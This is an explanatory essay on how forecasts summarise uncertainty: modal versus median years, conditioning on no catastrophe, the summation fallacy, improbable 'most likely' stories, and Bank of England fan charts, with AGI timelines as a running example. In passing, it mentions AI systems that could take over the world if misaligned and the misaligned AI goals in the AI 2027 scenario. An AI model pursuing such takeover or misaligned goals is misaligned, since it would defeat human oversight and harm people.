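# Forecasting the most likely future or a distribution over futures, and forecasting on condition that no catastrophe occurs

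## What does a forecast leave out when it names one future or assumes no catastrophe?

Long-range forecasters estimate what will happen years or decades ahead, such as how many people will be alive, how warm the climate will be, or when a technology will arrive. Nobody can know these things, so a forecaster considers many futures possible, some more likely than others, and must decide how much of this to publish. The forecaster can name only the most likely future or give probabilities for many. The forecaster must also decide whether to include futures in which a catastrophe prevents the event being forecast.

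Naming one future or assuming no catastrophe can be reasonable, but each leaves out part of what the forecaster believes, and a reader who sees only the result often cannot tell that something is missing. A small example with made-up numbers shows how much is left out.

### One event, six outcomes

A *predictive distribution* is a forecast that gives a probability to every possible outcome, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that forecasts should take this form, though he grants that decisions, reporting rules and tradition still create demand for single-number forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a new machine a 10% chance of first going on sale in year 1, 25% in year 2, 20% in year 3, 15% in year 4, 10% in year 5, and 20% later or never.

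The *mode* is the single most likely value, here year 2. It is her best single guess, but she gives it a 75% chance of being wrong. It also depends on the length of the periods used. In two-year blocks, years 1–2 and years 3–4 have 35% each, so no single block is the most likely.

The *median* is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The cumulative probability is 10% by the end of year 1, 35% by the end of year 2 and 55% by the end of year 3, so the median falls in year 3. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore publish different years if one reports the mode and the other the median.

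The *mean* is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. It does not exist here, because "never" is not a number of years. If "never" is treated as infinitely late, any chance of it makes the average infinite. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short essay on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), makes this point and mentions a fix, which is to average only over the futures in which the event happens. That average still depends heavily on how late the late arrivals are. If the last 20% is split evenly between late arrival and never, the average is 4.8 years when the late arrivals all come in year 20 and 8.1 when they come in year 50. The mode and the median are the same in both cases.

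Forecasters often show the spread with an *80% interval*, which runs from the date by which the event has a 10% chance of happening to the date by which it has a 90% chance. For the machine, the interval starts at the end of year 1 and ends sometime after year 5, or has no end if the chance of arrival never reaches 90%. This distribution has a *right skew*, meaning that most of the probability is on early dates and the rest is spread over a long tail of later ones. Forecasts of dates tend to have this shape because an event cannot arrive before today but can always be delayed.

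*Broad timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario. The forecast is a distribution over when AI will match the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The mode, or most likely year, is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. A forecast that named only 2028 would leave out the 73% chance that such AI has not arrived by then, and that it could arrive after 2050.

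Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) note in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* that the mean, median and mode coincide when a distribution is symmetric with one peak. Not specifying which one a forecast gives is harmless in that case, but not when the distribution is skewed. Gneiting simulates a volatile asset price whose median is 0.455 times its mean, so a forecaster who understood the process perfectly would have two very different correct answers, depending on whether they were asked for the mean or the median.

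A *scenario* is a described course of events, with or without a probability attached. A writer may pick it because it is instructive, alarming, or easy to follow, even if it is not the most likely course.

### Taking the catastrophe out

Now suppose that in the 10% of futures where the machine never goes on sale, a catastrophe always comes first. The forecaster may want to exclude these futures and say when the machine will go on sale if no catastrophe happens.

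For this she needs *conditional probability*, the chance of one thing given another. She divides the chance that both things hold by the chance that the condition holds. Here the condition is that no catastrophe comes first, which has a 90% chance, so she removes the catastrophe and divides the probability of each remaining outcome by 0.9.

| Outcome | All futures | Running total | Given no catastrophe | Running total |
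|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Year 2 | 25% | 35% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Year 3 | 20% | 55% | 22.2% | 61.1% |
| Year 4 | 15% | 70% | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Year 5 | 10% | 80% | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Later | 10% | 90% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Never (catastrophe) | 10% | 100% | none | |

The chance of a sale by year 3 rises from 55% to 61%, though nothing about the machine has changed. The mode is still year 2. The median is still in year 3 but comes earlier. If the probability is spread evenly over that year, the median moves from three quarters of the way through to the halfway point. The 80% interval changes more, shrinking as its far end moves from the very last of the late arrivals to somewhere in the first tenth of them.

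A forecast that names only the most likely outcome leaves out every other outcome, and usually the probability of the one it names. A forecast that assumes no catastrophe leaves out the catastrophic outcomes and raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion. A reader can undo this if the forecaster also states the chance of catastrophe. For example, if that chance is 10%, a conditional probability of 61.1% becomes 0.9 times 61.1%, or 55%. But a reader can't recover the probabilities from a forecast of "year 2" alone, because a forecaster who gives year 2 a 25% chance and one who gives it 95% would publish the same forecast.

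How much the conditioning matters depends on how much it strikes out. A 10% catastrophe raises the other probabilities by a ninth; a 50% catastrophe would double them. (Forecasters also use "conditional on no catastrophe" in other senses. Striking out and rescaling is the simplest.)

### What counts as a catastrophe, and as a transformation

The catastrophe in the example only needed to be large enough to stop a machine from going on sale. Forecasts about humanity's long-range future involve a larger kind, the *existential catastrophe*, which is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

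Extinction is the easier half of that definition, but the philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that it too needs refining. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count. And if our descendants evolve into a new species, or give way to other beings of comparable intelligence and sentience, that need not be a loss. The catastrophe would be the premature end of all intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

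This leaves out several futures that seem about as bad. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a worldwide totalitarian regime that never falls, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. To include such cases, Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom define existential catastrophe in terms of the destruction of potential.

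But potential is hard to define. If it means the best future that is still possible, almost nothing destroys it. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humans die out. Under this definition humanity keeps its potential, because the best future is still possible, yet people wanted the term "existential catastrophe" for exactly this sort of event. Greaves concludes that a workable notion of potential comes down to expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities, and that an existential catastrophe is an event that removes a large fraction of that value.

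That repair makes the definition depend on a probability judgement. Two forecasters could agree on everything that happened in a century and still disagree about whether a dictatorship was an existential catastrophe, because one put the chance of escape at 1% and the other at 40%. Greaves also describes a regime whose permanence only its inner circle knows about. Everyone else could live for generations after the catastrophe without being able to tell that the forecast's condition had failed. "Given no existential catastrophe" is therefore a looser condition than "given that humans are not extinct", which writer and reader can easily understand the same way. It may also exclude futures in which the forecast event could still happen, since a permanent dictatorship might go on inventing machines.

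Some forecasts exclude a wider class of events than catastrophes, including welcome ones, because present trends would stop being a guide. Here a *transformative event* is one that puts civilisation on a fundamentally different course. The phrase comes from Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, who sort long-run futures into a continued status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. They cite agriculture and industrialisation as major changes of course. They admit that the borders are fuzzy. Ordinary trends can compound over centuries into a radically different world, and a technological breakthrough can lead to catastrophe. They also think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future. If they are right, a forecast that assumes no transformation and reaches far enough ahead covers only the less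 likely futures.

For AI, Ord sets the threshold at systems that could take over the world if they were misaligned (if their aims conflicted with ours) and that are doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

### One sentence, several meanings

The sentence "AI will do X in 2030" may mean that 2030 is the most likely year for X, that X has an even chance of happening by then, or that X is certain to happen that year. If 2030 ends without X, the speaker who was certain was wrong, but the other two had allowed for that outcome. A speaker who meant the most likely year (the mode), and who held the beliefs in the worked example with 2030 as year 2, gave it a 65% chance. A speaker who meant the median, measured to the end of the year, gave it 50%.

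A forecast that says what "will" happen may mean that the outcome is certain or only that it is probable. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) showed people distributions, such as the running times of laptop batteries, and studied how people used and understood statements about these distributions. "Will" could indicate a certain outcome, but more often it indicated one that was simply probable.

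Adding the word "likely" helps less than one would hope. Official scales in climate science and intelligence work reserve it for chances above 55% or 66%. In an experiment in *What is a “likely” amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022), participants saw a skewed distribution of exam results in which the most common score had a 25% chance, the same as year 2 above. About 65% called that score likely, but only 20% said so of the four lowest scores, which together also had a 25% chance. Participants who answered every comprehension question correctly chose in the same way, so misreading the graph does not explain the result. In other experiments in the series, people marked off a "likely" range and then put its chance at 60–70%, often when the graph showed less than 50%. So a reader told that year 2 is "likely" may think its chance is more than double the forecaster's figure.

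Forecasters also differ in what they report. The economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, quoted by Gneiting, observed that those who ask for a "best prediction" seldom define "best", and that some people may answer with a mean, others with a median or a mode. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested which of these people report, using nearly 4,000 answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asked people what they would be earning in four months. Taken together, the answers were consistent with rational forecasts of the mode but not of the mean or the median. Answers from younger respondents with below-median incomes were consistent with none of the three. Forecasts of US output by the Federal Reserve's own staff were consistent only with the mean. On AGI, *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* offers the guess that most people have the median in mind. A commenter replied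 that they usually think of the mode, which makes the wait for AGI look shorter.

Switching between the mode and the median can make a forecast seem to change when it hasn't. If a newspaper reports the mode of the worked example in spring and the median in autumn, it will say that the machine has slipped from year 2 to year 3, though the forecast is the same. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, objects in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to press reports that compared its old modal year with newer medians, and to others that treated the modal year as a confident prediction. Ord suspects that most people take a named year to be the point from which they may complain that the thing has not happened.

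Petroleum geologists ran into the same confusion with skewed estimates. According to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for the profession, "most likely" came to mean different things to different prospectors, and most of them now work with cumulative curves. They can plot tentative low and high estimates at the 10% and 90% points, then check whether the resulting mean and the values at 1%, 50% and 99% are plausible. For surveys of AI experts, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving at least two points of the distribution instead of one median year, for example a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That wording restores much of the spread, but it needs another clause to specify whether the remaining 20% includes the futures in which a catastrophe comes first.

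## Why is the most likely story usually an unlikely one?

Many long-range forecasts are stories in which one event leads to another until something important happens. Even if the writer picks the most likely event at every step, the whole story can have a tiny chance of coming true and can reach its ending far too early. It may not even be the most likely story the writer could have told.

The *most likely path* is the sequence of events with the highest joint probability, the chance that all of them happen. A *stepwise path* is built by repeatedly choosing the most likely next step. The two can differ, and both are usually improbable.

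### Ten likely steps, one unlikely story

Suppose a story has ten steps, and the forecaster gives each one a 70% chance if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 2.8%. The chance of just the first two steps happening is 49%. For the ten-step story to be as likely as not, each step would need a chance of about 93%.

Each 70% is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, so this arithmetic does not assume that the steps are independent. If the forecaster had instead given each step a 70% chance on its own, the chance of all ten could be higher, because the steps might share a cause. In the extreme case where one cause decides all ten, they would all happen 70% of the time.

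Details lower the probability of a story just as steps do. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to make the high-level points the most likely ones, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. His example is the goals of the AI systems in the story. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, lists many goals such systems might have and tries to assign them probabilities, but the scenario had to show one. A reader who multiplied together the probabilities of all the story's details would get a number close to zero, which would be little evidence about whether the main points were right.

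### Most likely times do not add up

Stories about the future often include dates. Adding up the most likely duration of each step puts the ending too early when the durations are right-skewed.

Suppose five steps follow one another, and the time each one takes has a *gamma distribution*, a right-skewed curve used for waiting times, with shape 2 and scale 3 months. It is as if each step had two consecutive stages, each ending at random after 3 months on average. The probability density at *t* months is (*t*/9)e^(−*t*/3), which rises from zero to a peak at 3 months and then falls slowly. The most likely time for a step is therefore 3 months, but the median is about 5 months and the mean is 6. A step has only a 26% chance of finishing within 3 months.

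Five steps of two stages each make ten stages, so if the steps are independent, the total time has a gamma distribution with shape 10 and the same scale of 3 months. Its mode is the shape minus one, times the scale, or 9 × 3 = 27 months. Its mean is the shape times the scale, or 30 months, and its median is about 29 months. Adding the most likely time for each of the five steps gives 15 months.

To finish within 15 months, the project must complete ten stages. One stage ends every 3 months on average, so about five would end in that time. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events like these, gives a 3.2% chance of ten or more when the average is five.

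| | One step | Five independent steps | Five steps that all take equally long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3 months | 27 months | 15 months |
| Median | 5 months | 29 months | 25 months |
| Mean | 6 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| 90% chance of finishing by | 12 months | 43 months | 58 months |
| Chance of finishing within 15 months | | 3.2% | 26% |

The last column shows complete dependence, in which a single cause, such as a shortage of money or staff, slows or speeds every step alike. The total is then five times one step, so the modes add up to the mode of the total. Real projects usually fall between the two columns. Shared causes make both the 15-month finish and very long delays more likely, though even with complete dependence the 15-month finish has only a one-in-four chance. Some steps depend on each other in the opposite way, for example when a slow design phase makes the building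 phase faster. This narrows the spread around 30 months and usually makes a very early finish even less likely.

The mean is 30 months in both cases because the mean of a total is always the sum of the means of its parts. When a project has many independent steps and none of them dominates, its total duration roughly follows a symmetric bell curve (the central limit theorem). The mode and median of the total are then close to the sum of the steps' means, well above the sum of their modes.

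Other summaries can't simply be added either. Five times the median step is 25 months, but the independent project has only a one-in-three chance of finishing by then. Adding cautious figures gives a total that is too high. Five times the 90% point of one step is 58 months, but the project has a 90% chance of finishing by month 43. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022) call this mistake the summation fallacy in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*. In their studies, professionals with estimating experience gave totals inconsistent with their own estimates for the individual tasks, mostly because they simply added the numbers. This made some totals too high and others too low, and made ranges far too wide.

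### How much of this shows up in real projects?

Software companies often add estimates this way. For *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, Jørgensen paid 44 companies in Europe and Asia to estimate a project and examined how they reached their totals. Thirty-two added single figures for the parts, which they either left undefined or gave a label such as "most likely effort". Only two added mean values.

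Jørgensen then used past records to estimate the size of this effect. In 42 small and medium-sized software projects, actual effort was most often close to the estimate, but on average it was 1.42 times as high. In 440 smaller tasks at a Norwegian company, the average was 1.16 times the estimate. A company that adds up many accurate "most likely" estimates for such projects or tasks should therefore expect to overrun by 42% or 16%, respectively, from the addition alone. These percentages are illustrations rather than industry averages, because Jørgensen used records he had to hand and had to assume that the estimators meant the most likely effort.

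The same happens with costs. *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a programme to buy 32 unmanned aircraft. The most likely costs of the parts add up to $2.47 billion, but a simulation using a range of costs for each part gives only about a 15% chance of spending that much or less. The median is $2.61 billion, and an 80% chance of staying within budget would require $2.79 billion. Most of the gap comes from software, which is most likely to cost $35.5 million per aircraft but could cost up to about $3 million less or as much as $17 million more.

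*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) draws on a larger set of records, covering 5,392 IT projects whose managers had typically presented their cost estimates as the most likely case. For the 4,677 projects with usable figures, the mode and the median of actual cost divided by estimated cost were both about 1, and overruns and underruns were equally common. If the teams had simply added the most likely costs of many independent parts, most projects should have gone over budget, but most did not. The mean ratio was still 1.8, because a minority of projects went far over budget. The worst had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

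Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that these extreme cases come from connections between the parts of a system, and they show in a computer simulation how one faulty component can set off a chain of problems in others. The same kind of dependence moves the 90% point in the table from 43 to 58 months. Their data probably understate the problem, since they leave out cancelled projects and companies that were unwilling to share records. The "most likely" figure was a fair guide to the typical result of one project but a poor guide to the total cost of hundreds.

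Long before these studies, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had named the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The students' best guesses averaged 34 days, but those who finished took 56 days on average, and only 30% of the group met their best guess. Fewer than half finished by the date they had given for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could.

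Adding up most likely times cannot explain all of this. Someone who judged every step accurately would still miss a date made by adding modes, but would almost always meet a worst-case date. The students were also too optimistic about the steps themselves. Buehler and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud and found that they mostly described how the work would go, and seldom how long similar work had taken before. In one experiment, the optimism disappeared when people were told to connect their past experience with the prediction. People predicting someone else's finishing time tended to guess too late. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* describes the usual explanation as a contrast between an inside view, which concentrates on the task at hand, and an outside view, which starts from how similar tasks turned out. A story about the future almost necessarily takes the inside view.

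People do not always underestimate how long tasks take, though. *Self-regulation of time* reports that researchers disagree about whether underestimates or overestimates are more common. People are more likely to overestimate small tasks than large ones, so splitting a project into small parts can cancel some of the error from adding their modes.

### The likeliest outcome may look like almost nothing that happens

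A most likely story gets more than dates wrong. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post that compares the scenario's early predictions with events, illustrates this with images. Suppose a computer makes each pixel of an image black with a 51% chance and white with a 49% chance, independently of the others. The most likely image is completely black, because black is the more likely colour for every pixel. Yet almost every image the computer draws is a grey speckle that is about 49% white.

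For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the all-black image is about 10^85 times as likely as any particular image with exactly 4,900 white pixels. But about 10^3007 images have exactly 4,900 white pixels, and only one is all black. About 95% of draws contain between 4,800 and 5,000 white pixels. The most likely image is therefore a misleading description of the process's output, because the computer will almost certainly never draw it.

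The black square is still the most likely image when neighbouring pixels tend to match. Typical images become patchy but still look quite unlike the black square, unless the matching is so strong that they are almost entirely one colour.

In information theory, the ordinary-looking results form the *typical set*, the sequences whose average surprise per item is close to the average for the whole process. The surprise of an outcome with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, and its average over all outcomes is the *entropy*, *H*. A typical sequence of *n* independent items therefore has a probability of roughly 2^(−*nH*). As sequences get longer, the chance that a sequence generated by the process belongs to the typical set approaches 100%, even though the set usually contains only a tiny fraction of all possible sequences.

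The most likely sequence is often outside the typical set. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence is all heads, but typical sequences contain about 10% tails. The all-heads sequence has a surprise of 0.152 bits per toss at any length, well below the coin's entropy of 0.469 bits per toss.

The ten-step story works like the coin. Suppose each step has two possible outcomes and a 70% chance of going to plan, regardless of the earlier steps. The most likely single history is the one in which every step goes to plan, and its probability is 2.8%. But the most likely number of departures from the plan is three, and there is a 70% chance of between two and four. A forecaster can therefore be almost sure that some step will depart from the plan, even though each individual step will probably go to plan.

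A stepwise path leaves such surprises out. If a field has a 5% chance of a breakthrough each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is no breakthrough. A story that picks the most likely outcome each month would therefore run for three years without one, even though the chance of at least one in that time is 84%. Lifland makes a similar point about algorithmic improvements in his comments on the same post. If the writers had asked each month which improvement was most likely to arrive, he says, they might have ended up with none, or with improvements that came very late. This is one reason the AI 2027 team did not follow the stepwise method strictly.

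Choosing the most likely next step each time can also miss the most likely path. Suppose a start-up has a 60% chance of staying independent and a 40% chance of being bought by a rival. If it stays independent, four equally likely things can happen to its product. If the rival buys it, there is a 90% chance that the rival closes the product down. A writer who always takes the most likely next step keeps the company independent and then picks one of the four outcomes, so the story has a 15% chance (0.6 × 0.25). The story in which the rival buys the company and closes the product has a 36% chance (0.4 × 0.9), but the writer ruled it out at the first step. To find the most likely path, a forecaster has to compare whole paths. Another commenter on the post points out that language models have the same difficulty, because always choosing the most likely next word need not produce the most likely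 sentence.

### The mode depends on how the outcomes are described

Whether the breakthrough appears in the three-year story depends on the length of the steps, even when the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. With monthly steps, "no breakthrough" is the more likely outcome in every month. With a single three-year step, "at least one breakthrough" is much more likely than none. The machine in the earlier example lost its single most likely year in the same way when two-year blocks replaced one-year ones.

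This affects outcomes without a natural order even more, because nothing fixes where one category ends and the next begins. Lifland's example is again the goals of AI systems. When he divides the possible goals very finely, his team's largest single probability is on AI that is very well aligned. But the team thought misalignment more likely overall in the situation the scenario describes. To use made-up numbers, if good alignment has a 20% chance and sixteen bad goals have 5% each, the most likely single outcome is the good one, even though a bad outcome of some kind is four times as likely. Merging the sixteen bad goals into one category switches the mode from good to bad. The scenario's writers made the broad choice first, settling on misalignment, and then picked one of the likelier specific goals.

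Both lists are correct, and neither is the natural way to divide the outcomes. A forecaster could make the future look reassuring by splitting the bad outcomes until each had a small probability, or alarming by splitting the good ones. A claim that an outcome is the most likely means little unless the reader knows what the alternatives were and how finely the forecaster divided them.

Even for numbers such as dates, the same belief can have a different mode depending on the scale. In the earlier example of a single step, the most likely time was 3 months. If the forecaster plots time on a logarithmic scale, where each equal distance along the axis multiplies the time by the same amount, a strip of fixed width covers more months the further right it lies. This raises the curve at longer times relative to shorter ones. The density is multiplied by *t*, and the curve peaks at 6 months instead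 of 3. If the forecaster thinks about speed instead (steps completed per month), the most likely speed corresponds to 9 months per step.

The median is about 5 months in all three cases, because changing the scale stretches some parts of the axis and squeezes others but doesn't move any outcome across the halfway point. The mean does depend on the scale. Averaging the logarithms and converting back to months gives about 4.6, compared with an ordinary mean of 6. This is a good reason to prefer the median when a forecast of a date has to be one number, but AI goals have no order and therefore no median.

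### Choosing a quantity and giving its distribution

Physicists face a similar problem with gases. The most likely exact arrangement of a gas's molecules is not useful to them, so they describe quantities such as temperature and pressure, which a vast number of arrangements share. The commenter who gave the pixel example likewise recommends forecasting a quantity that summarises what matters, such as the number of breakthroughs by some date.

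For the random image, a useful quantity is the share of white pixels. Its most likely value is 49%, and nearly every draw is within about one percentage point of that, so even the mode is informative. For the AI goals, the useful quantity might be the total chance of misalignment, with one specific goal as an illustration. For the five-step project, it is the finishing time. The forecaster can give a median of 29 months, with an 80% interval from 19 to 43, without guessing which steps will run late.

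Getting such a distribution takes more than asking for a low and a high figure. A common method called PERT takes a minimum, a most likely and a maximum value for each part and estimates the mean as (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6. The formula is sound enough, but Jørgensen reports that when software professionals gave ranges they were supposed to be 90% sure of, the ranges contained the real figure only about 30% of the time. The companies in his survey also tended to put the maximum no further from the most likely value than the minimum was, which removes the skew. With ranges as narrow as theirs, PERT would reach only 72% of the true mean effort in the first of his two sets of records, compared with 70% from simply adding the most likely values.

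Jørgensen suggests starting from past errors instead. The estimator picks a distribution for each part based on how far off earlier estimates for similar work were. A computer then draws a value for every part and adds them up, thousands of times. The simulation also includes, as separate items, risks that affect several parts at once and an allowance for work nobody has thought of. The result is a distribution for the total, and a company might use its median for planning and its 85% point for the budget. He presents this as an outline and says parts of it still need testing.

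A forecaster can also make a prediction without simulating the steps. The Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a method that Kahneman and Dan Lovallo proposed, in which the planner collects similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results and compares the new project with it. Those results already include delays that no planner would have written into the story. The method needs enough finished cases that really are similar, and a forecaster of something that has never happened may have few or none. The forecaster can still simulate the steps, but the answer depends heavily on how long they think the worst delays could be and how many steps the same delay could affect.

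## Why do some forecasters publish a central path or a few scenarios?

Central banks, climate scientists and research institutes publish single paths into the future, or small sets of them, even though any single path is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener did so in *The Year 2000* (1967), their book of forecasts for the last third of the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2017), who evaluated the book's technology forecasts, notes that people sometimes call Kahn, a military strategist, a "father of scenario analysis".

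Kahn and Wiener built their book around a *surprise-free projection*, a picture of the future that contains nothing they would find surprising. The projection can depart from present trends where they already expect a change. If they expect birth rates to fall, for example, it includes the fall.

Kahn and Wiener thought this future was less surprising than any other single future they could describe, but they did not claim it was likely. A third of a century without surprises would be very surprising, just as three years without a breakthrough were unlikely in the earlier example. They used the projection as a baseline and described other futures by how each differed from it.

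They were more willing to say how likely individual developments were. The book lists 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright had a panel assess the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the items good and timely forecasts, but accepted about 80% of those in computing and communications. Readers can check each item on such a list separately, but the surprise-free projection as a whole was never meant to be tested that way.

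### What a story can do that a distribution cannot

A scenario specifies which outcomes occur together, so the reader can check whether they are compatible. Separate distributions for economic growth and inflation don't show which values of one go with which values of the other. Britton, Fisher and Whitley explain why this matters in *The Inflation Report projections*, an article from the Bank of England's bulletin of February 1998. A rise in demand usually pushes output and inflation up together, but a jump in oil prices usually raises inflation and lowers output. A reader who knows only that inflation may turn out high therefore cannot tell whether to prepare for a boom or a slump.

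A *joint distribution*, which gives the probability of every combination of values, would contain the same information and more. Akram, Binning and Maih (2016) show how to calculate these probabilities, which charts of the separate variables cannot show, from the thousands of simulated futures behind a forecast. But nobody can read thousands of simulated futures, and many forecasters have no model that could produce them.

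Scenarios also show which assumptions lead to which results. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios built on two questions: whether AI that automates research makes progress much faster, and whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each scenario lists its assumptions and splits into two endings. In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data, AI agents remain unreliable, companies adopt the technology slowly and investors lose interest. A leading company then gambles on one enormous training run. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model openly, and criminals use altered copies in a wave of cyberattacks. A reader who thinks developers can get around the data shortage can see which part of the story to reject, which would not be clear from a 20% probability for the whole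 scenario.

Audiences also seem to take in paths more easily than distributions. When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting, he found that the public, the media and the markets paid most attention to the Bank's single most likely path. The press rarely published the charts showing the probabilities around it.

The last argument is that a scenario can be more honest than a probability. If nobody has any basis for choosing between 5% and 30%, printing "15%" suggests knowledge that the forecaster does not have. A scenario lets the forecaster describe a danger without making up a number for it.

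Choosing scenarios already involves judging probabilities, which weakens this argument. A forecaster leaves out futures that seem too unlikely to matter, and readers assume that the ones included deserve attention. Readers may also treat five scenarios as equally likely, or take the middle one as the forecast. The Centre for Future Generations chose its five partly because they were varied and thought-provoking, so readers can't infer how likely each one is from how many there are.

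### How the Bank of England built its fan chart

Central banks have published forecasts in all these formats. An interest rate change takes a year or two to have most of its effect on inflation, so a central bank has to act on a forecast and then explain its decision to the public.

From 1993 the Bank of England published a line showing its central projection for inflation, with a shaded area around it. The area extended above and below the line by the average size of the Bank's errors over the previous ten years, so inflation should have ended up inside it a little more than half the time. Britton and colleagues report that readers concentrated on the line and made too much of small changes in it, and that they often mistook the edges of the shaded area for the highest and lowest possible values.

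In February 1996 the Bank replaced this with the *fan chart*, which shows a whole distribution for inflation at each future date. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, later took over responsibility for it. The chart needs three numbers for each date:

- the mode, which follows from the assumptions the committee thinks most likely
- the spread, which starts from past forecast errors and which the committee can widen or narrow
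- the skew, which the Bank measures as the mean minus the mode

To find the skew, the committee looks for risks that lie more in one direction than the other. In 1997, for instance, several building societies (lenders owned by their customers) became banks, and their members received windfall payments. The Bank's central view was that people would spend only a small part of this money in the first year, but it thought higher spending was much more likely than lower spending. For each risk, the staff put an alternative assumption into a model and see how much inflation changes. The committee then gives the alternative a probability, and the staff multiply the change by that probability and add up the results for all the risks.

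Suppose the most likely inflation rate in two years is 2.5%, and the committee gives a weight of 30% to one lopsided risk that would add 1 percentage point to inflation. The skew is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 points, so the mean is 2.8%.

The Bank then fits a *two-piece normal* distribution, which consists of the left half of one bell curve and the right half of another, scaled so that they meet at the mode. If the two curves have standard deviations σ₁ on the left and σ₂ on the right, then

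mean − mode = √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁).

For a skew of 0.3 points and an overall standard deviation of 1 point, σ₁ is about 0.80 and σ₂ is about 1.18. The chance that inflation exceeds the mode is σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), or 59%, and the median is about 2.7%. The chance that it falls within 0.05 points of the 2.5% "most likely" figure is only about 4%.

The darkest band on the chart covers the 10% of probability around the mode. Each pair of lighter bands adds another 10%, until the fan covers 90%. The remaining 10% is in the white space around the fan, so inflation should fall outside the fan about one time in ten. According to the note under the chart, these probabilities were the committee's best estimate, and nobody could assess them with any precision.

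Britton and colleagues thought drawing the chart was useful in itself, because the committee had to discuss how its central view could be wrong and record what it decided. But the chart left out one large source of uncertainty, since the Bank's forecasts at that time assumed that UK interest rates would not change.

### What the Federal Reserve asks its policymakers

The Federal Reserve also asks for the most likely outcome, but it asks policymakers individually. Four times a year, each participant in the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, projects the most likely growth, unemployment and inflation over the next few years. Participants base these projections on the interest rates they consider appropriate, which they also submit. A participant who expects colleagues to choose the wrong policy must therefore forecast an economy he or she does not expect.

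The Fed publishes the median and range of these answers, and both are easy to misread. The median is the middle answer when the participants' answers are put in order, so inflation does not necessarily have an even chance of ending up above it. The range shows how much the participants disagree, but is a poor measure of how unsure each of them is. If every participant thought 2% inflation most likely but would not be surprised by anything from 0% to 4%, the published range would be just 2%.

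Participants separately say whether their uncertainty is higher than, lower than or similar to the average of the past 20 years, and whether they see the risks as mainly upward, mainly downward or balanced. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017) describes the committee's plan to add fan charts whose width is based on past forecast errors. The Fed began publishing them that year. The bands extend equally far above and below the median projection, even when most participants think the risks lie on one side. The Fed reports that judgement only in the verbal answers beside the chart, whereas the Bank of England built its own into the shape of its fan.

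### Why Bernanke wanted to drop the fan chart

Inflation in Britain rose far above the Bank of England's forecasts in 2021 and 2022, and the Bank then asked Bernanke for an independent review. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) found that private forecasters in Britain and other central banks had made errors of similar size, but he still recommended abolishing the Bank's fan charts.

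Bernanke accepted past forecast errors as a reasonable starting point for the width of the fan. But the committee then adjusted the width and skew with little or no quantitative analysis, which made its judgements look more precise than they were. It also did not systematically adjust the charts for different variables together, though a wider range for inflation should affect the ranges for growth and unemployment. Making the charts consistent would take hundreds of simulations, which Bernanke thought impractical. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed said the charts were of little use for communicating uncertainty.

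The skew could show what worried the committee most. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes deputy governor Dave Ramsden, who at a press conference in November 2022 described a "historically large skew" as the way the Bank quantified the risk of higher inflation. Anyone who looked only at the central path would have missed that risk.

Bernanke had a different complaint about the central path. It was a forecast of what would happen if interest rates followed the path implied by financial markets and the government did what it had already announced. The committee did not always believe either assumption:

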